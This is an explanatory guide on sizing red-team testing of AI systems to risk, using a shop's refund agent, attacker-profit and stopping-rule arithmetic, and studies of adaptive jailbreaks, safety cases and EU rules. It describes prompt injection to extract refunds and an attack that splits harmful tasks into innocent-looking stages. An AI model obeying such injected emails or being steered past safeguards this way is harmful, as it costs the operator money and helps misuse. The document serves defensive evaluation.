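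The shop should still spend an afternoon testing the bot. One employee can run a public list of known jailbreaks, check the bot's replies to harmful requests, and try to talk it into a discount. This costs a few hundred dollars and would catch a basic mistake, such as a filter left switched off. The shop can then stop, but should test again if the bot gains access to orders, starts reading customers' reviews, or can quote prices that the shop will honour.

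### An email agent that can issue refunds

The same shop now gives an agent control of its support inbox. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can refund up to $400 to the card that paid. The most likely attacker is a customer who would use prompt injection to get a refund while keeping a chair.

The attacker sees the agent's reply and whether the money arrives, and needs a real order for each try. They may be able to practise on a similar agent first. A fair test would therefore let testers practise on a copy without limit, then count how often their finished emails work on the real system with ordinary orders.

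Thieves can already get money without an injection by claiming that the parcel never arrived. If the shop's staff pay small claims without checking, an injection helps a thief only with the larger claims that a person would have questioned.

Let F be the cost of finding a text that works, m the number of emails the attacker sends, q the share that succeed, g the refund, and c the cost of each email, including the order and account behind it. The attacker's expected profit is

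m × (q × g − c) − F.

Suppose the search costs $1,000, half of the emails work, each refund is $400 and each email costs $20. Each email earns $180 on average, so the attacker recovers the cost of the search by the sixth email. With 200 emails, the profit is $35,000.

If the shop tested the agent and fixed enough weaknesses to make the search ten times as expensive, the attacker would still make $26,000. Requiring human approval for refunds above $30 works better. Each email then earns 0.5 × $30 − $20, a loss of $5, so the attack loses money even if the search cost nothing. Raising the search cost F deters people who plan to send only a few emails, while lowering the gain g deters every thief once q × g is below c.

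The limit also has to be worth its cost to the shop. Suppose the shop makes 20,000 refunds a year, 6,000 of them are above $30, and a person needs $2 worth of time to check each of those against the order record. Suppose too that testing and fixes would cost $15,000 a year and lower the success rate from 50% to 5%. If 200 fraudulent emails arrive each year and the reviewers catch the large false claims, the yearly costs are:

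| Measure | Cost of the measure | Expected fraud | Total | Total if every email works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Testing and fixes | $15,000 | $4,000 | $19,000 | $95,000 |
| $30 limit | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |

The limit costs less in its worst case than testing does in its expected case, but only if a review costs less than about $2.67. At $5 per review, the limit would cost $33,000 in all, so testing would be the better purchase as long as the success rate stayed at 5%. A shop that can't afford reviews has to accept the risk in the last column or issue refunds more slowly so that it can cancel payments when a pattern appears.

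If the limit applies to each payment, a deceived agent can still make 13 payments of $30, so the limit should cover each customer's total over a month or more. Ordinary software should enforce it, because an attacker who can persuade the model to pay can also persuade it to ignore a limit written in its instructions.

The agent has access to customers' orders as well as money, so an email might ask it for another customer's address. The agent doesn't need that address to answer the sender, so the shop should let it open only orders that belong to the customer it is answering. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025), a law firm's summary of British government guidance, lists a risk assessment of system permissions among the steps for both developers and operators.

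With the limit, an attacker whose emails all worked would make $10 on each, or $2,000 from 200 emails, before paying for the search. Without it, the same attacker could make $76,000. The limit therefore also lets the shop test against a weaker attacker, one who can justify a few days' work rather than one who might hire a specialist for months.

### When to stop

Suppose testers try 300 attacks on the refund agent and all of them fail. As the bound for tests with no successes showed, each attempt could still have about a 1% chance of working. An attacker with 200 independent tries would then succeed at least once with probability

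1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To hold that probability to 5%, the chance per attempt must be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about 0.026%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 11,700 trials without a success. More generally, if the attacker has k tries, the tester needs

n = k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58k

clean trials, or 58 for every try the attacker gets.

11,700 trials would cost about $585 at $0.05 per automated attempt. If a skilled person needed five minutes for each, the trials would take 975 hours. Only automated attacks can realistically run that many trials, but they can miss weaknesses that people find, as the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed.

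It is often easier to limit an attacker's tries (k) than to run more trials (n). If the shop reliably stops a customer after three suspicious emails, about 175 clean trials are enough to meet the 5% target for each customer, though someone with many accounts gets many more tries. The shop could also choose a looser target. With the $30 limit, it might accept a 50% chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once in 200 tries, which requires about 860 clean trials.

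All these figures understate the risk from adaptive attackers, because the calculation assumes that the attacker draws from the same attacks as the tester and learns nothing. Suppose an attacker starts with the 0.026% chance of success per try that 11,700 clean trials allow, but learns enough to double it after every 50 tries. The chance of at least one success in 200 tries is then more than 17%, compared with 5% for an attacker who learns nothing. The trials also provide no evidence that the deployment resists techniques the testers never tried, and an attacker can reuse a text once it works.

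Clean trials also count only for the version the testers attacked. If they find a weakness on trial 250 and the developer fixes it, the count restarts at zero, because the fix may have opened another weakness. Testers who still count the first 249 trials, or who repeat a test until they get a clean run, report a better result than their evidence supports.

With skilled testers, recording how much effort they spend before the first success is more informative. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that users try to misuse. An automated attacker breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking stages and revises its requests after each reply. It can try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns each. On Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, this attack raised the agent's average score for completing the harmful task from 35.1 out of 100 with a single prompt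 to 72.7.

However, the attack has to suit the system. An adaptive attack designed for chatbots scored only 27.0 on the same agent, less than the single prompt, even though it could try five plans. A developer who used only that attack would have thought that adapting the attack made no difference.

Talokar and colleagues plot the share of tasks broken within one plan, two plans and so on, and add up these shares to get a single number. Unlike the usual success rate, this total depends on how many plans it takes to break an agent. For example, if two hypothetical agents both fail on 60% of tasks within ten plans, the total is 6.0 for one whose failures all come on the first plan and 0.6 for one whose failures all come on the tenth.

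Plotting the number of tasks broken against the number of attack plans tried can help testers decide when to stop. They should continue while new plans still break more tasks. If the curve has flattened, that type of attack has probably found most of what it can, and they should try a different type before concluding anything about the agent. Doubling the number of plans from five to ten raised Qwen3-Next's score only from 67.8 to 72.7, and the margins of error overlap.

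Testers can also waste effort by repeating the same requests too many times. In a simulation with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 tries per request measured the spread of difficulty almost as well as 1,000. The estimate applies only to the kind of requests in the sample, so after 50 tries, adding new requests is probably better than repeating the old ones.

If an attacker wants money, it is reasonable to stop testing once informed, adaptive testers have spent about as much as that attacker could hope to gain. For the refund agent, this is around $2,000 with the limit and $76,000 without it. A clean result suggests that most thieves would lose money trying, but it doesn't prove that none will succeed, since some will be luckier or more skilled than the testers. The rule fails if an attacker can do far more harm than they gain. A resentful former employee who wants the agent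 to delete every order earns nothing from it, so the shop should base its testing budget on the potential damage instead.

The shop should test the agent again when it gets a new tool, a higher limit or a new source of outside text, or when its model, instructions or filters change. News of an attack on a similar product is another reason to retest. The shop can rerun old attacks automatically after each small change, and bring in skilled testers when the agent gains a power that would make an attack more profitable.

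### Ranking attacks with a questionnaire

The shop's calculation needed only one attacker and one main loss. An organisation with dozens of models may first need to decide which attacks to examine. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a way to do this without a specialist. The system's owner chooses an attacker and answers a questionnaire, rating from 0 to 1 how easily that attacker could meet each condition for an attack and how much each kind of damage would matter. The software then scores every attack on its list from 0 to 10.

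For an attack that works only digitally, the score is roughly

10 × feasibility × published success rate × impact.

Feasibility is the product of the owner's ratings for each condition, rescaled. The success rate comes from a collection of published attacks on similar systems. For example, an attack on the refund agent with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.6 and an impact of 0.7 would score about 3.4. If the owner rated the impact at 0.4 instead, the attack would score 1.9 and might rank below several other attacks.

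These ratings are the weakest input, because most owners have little basis for choosing between 0.4 and 0.7. The success rates aren't much more reliable. A language model extracted them from papers, and its average accuracy was 0.8 when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand. More than half of the papers concern computer vision. The questionnaire also has no question about how many queries an attack needs, and the experts who reviewed the method wanted one added.

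The published impact formula gives a lower impact when the damage is more severe, which contradicts the accompanying explanation, so a "1 −" is probably missing. The formula that adjusts for a new defence multiplies the old score by the attack's new success rate, although the old score already includes the old rate. In the paper's example, a defence lowers an attack's success rate to 30% and its score from 6.0 to 1.8. If the rate had been 60% before, the score should only have halved, to 3.0.

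The method did well when tested on six real systems, including a malware classifier and a model that ranks product reviews. Three experts rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But they had seen the rankings before they judged them, the owners who agreed with the rankings had also filled in the questionnaires, and nobody attacked the systems to see whether the top-ranked attacks worked. None of the six was a chatbot or an agent. The method is a reasonable way to make a first list for step 5, but it doesn't set the number of trials or a stopping point.

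### Turning jailbreak effort into expected harm

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it.

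The process makes a developer commit to a requirement before seeing the results, and it treats the first assessment as temporary. Its weak point is the final step. If a team of experts breaks the safeguards in 40 hours, the developer can't determine from the principles alone whether 40 hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses what thresholds would fit a given level of risk.

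*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an answer for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a lone novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, testers try to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each tester needs. A model then converts this time into expected harm.

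Let r be the number of requests answered, Q the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the days spent getting past the safeguards. If p₀(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days with an unguarded assistant, and p₁(t) is the chance with a guarded one, then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

Novices make the same progress but take longer, and some will give up. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a novice would request two a day, so the project takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. If testers needed an extra day to get each answer past the safeguards, the project takes 90 days with the guarded one. Suppose also that 20 people a year attempt the project, that 30% of them would work for 30 days but only 5% for 90, and that 10% of those who finish succeed. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.6 a year to 0.1. The risk that the assistant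 adds is the expected number of successes times the harm per success, minus the harm that would happen without the assistant.

The same example shows why universal jailbreaks matter so much. If someone can find one in ten days and then use it for every request, the project takes 40 days. If 25% of the novices would work that long, the expected number of successes rises back to 0.5 a year.

Clymer and colleagues also offer a way to include account bans without ending the test early. Testers keep their accounts, but the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their total, based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account. This would fill a gap in tests such as those of GPT-5.6, where nobody reported how much the flags would have delayed a real attacker.

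The weakest inputs are those the testers can't measure: how many people will attempt the project, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed. The developer has to ask experts for these figures. If 15% of novices would work for 90 days, rather than 5%, the expected harm triples even though the jailbreak test result is the same. Clymer and colleagues describe their approach as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that it is generally better than no model. It is probably most useful for comparing safeguards, because many of the uncertain figures are the same for each one.

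The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example continues testing after release and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit because the harmful projects were slow. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the argument fails for fast attacks, which they leave to future work. A refund thief needs only minutes, so for that deployment a spending limit that works from the first fraudulent email is more useful than a promise to respond within a month.

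### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks to address. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

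This wording allows a company to do less for a harmless system than for a dangerous one, but it doesn't specify which attacker to assume, what success rate is tolerable, or how many clean trials are enough. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define those three terms. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

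Companies have longer to prepare than the Act first gave them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The furniture shop's two systems probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't settle how much the shop should test them even after those dates.

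Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show compliance another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter also states that assessment and mitigation "should be proportionate to the risks", and that safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

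The code is more specific than Article 15 about how to test:

- Testers must at least match the ability of the relevant attackers to get dangerous help from the model.
- The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.
- Testers need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- The developer must describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold.

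Twenty business days is about 160 working hours for one person. That is much longer than the six hours an expert at the UK institute needed to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but a large group of attackers could put in more than 160 hours in a day. The twenty days also include designing, debugging and analysing the test, so they aren't a stopping rule. The code doesn't define "sufficiently robust" either, so a developer still has to choose an acceptable level of risk and justify it to the EU's AI Office.

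The code requires developers to review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Such reasons include a safeguard becoming much less effective, or a serious incident or near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk, even one involving a similar model from another company. A universal jailbreak of a rival's model could therefore be a reason for a developer to re-examine its own.

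In the United States, NIST's taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary for attackers' goals, knowledge and access, which helps with the first three steps of the procedure. Shapira and colleagues point out that system owners must still decide which risks to prioritize.

To test in proportion to risk, a company has to estimate the risk before it runs the test that would help to measure it, and none of these documents removes that difficulty. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly deals with it by having developers run lighter tests throughout a model's life and expand the assessment when the results warrant it. A smaller company can do the same. The furniture shop could spend an afternoon trying known attacks on its refund agent, set the spending limit regardless of the result, and hire skilled testers only if it later wants to raise that limit.
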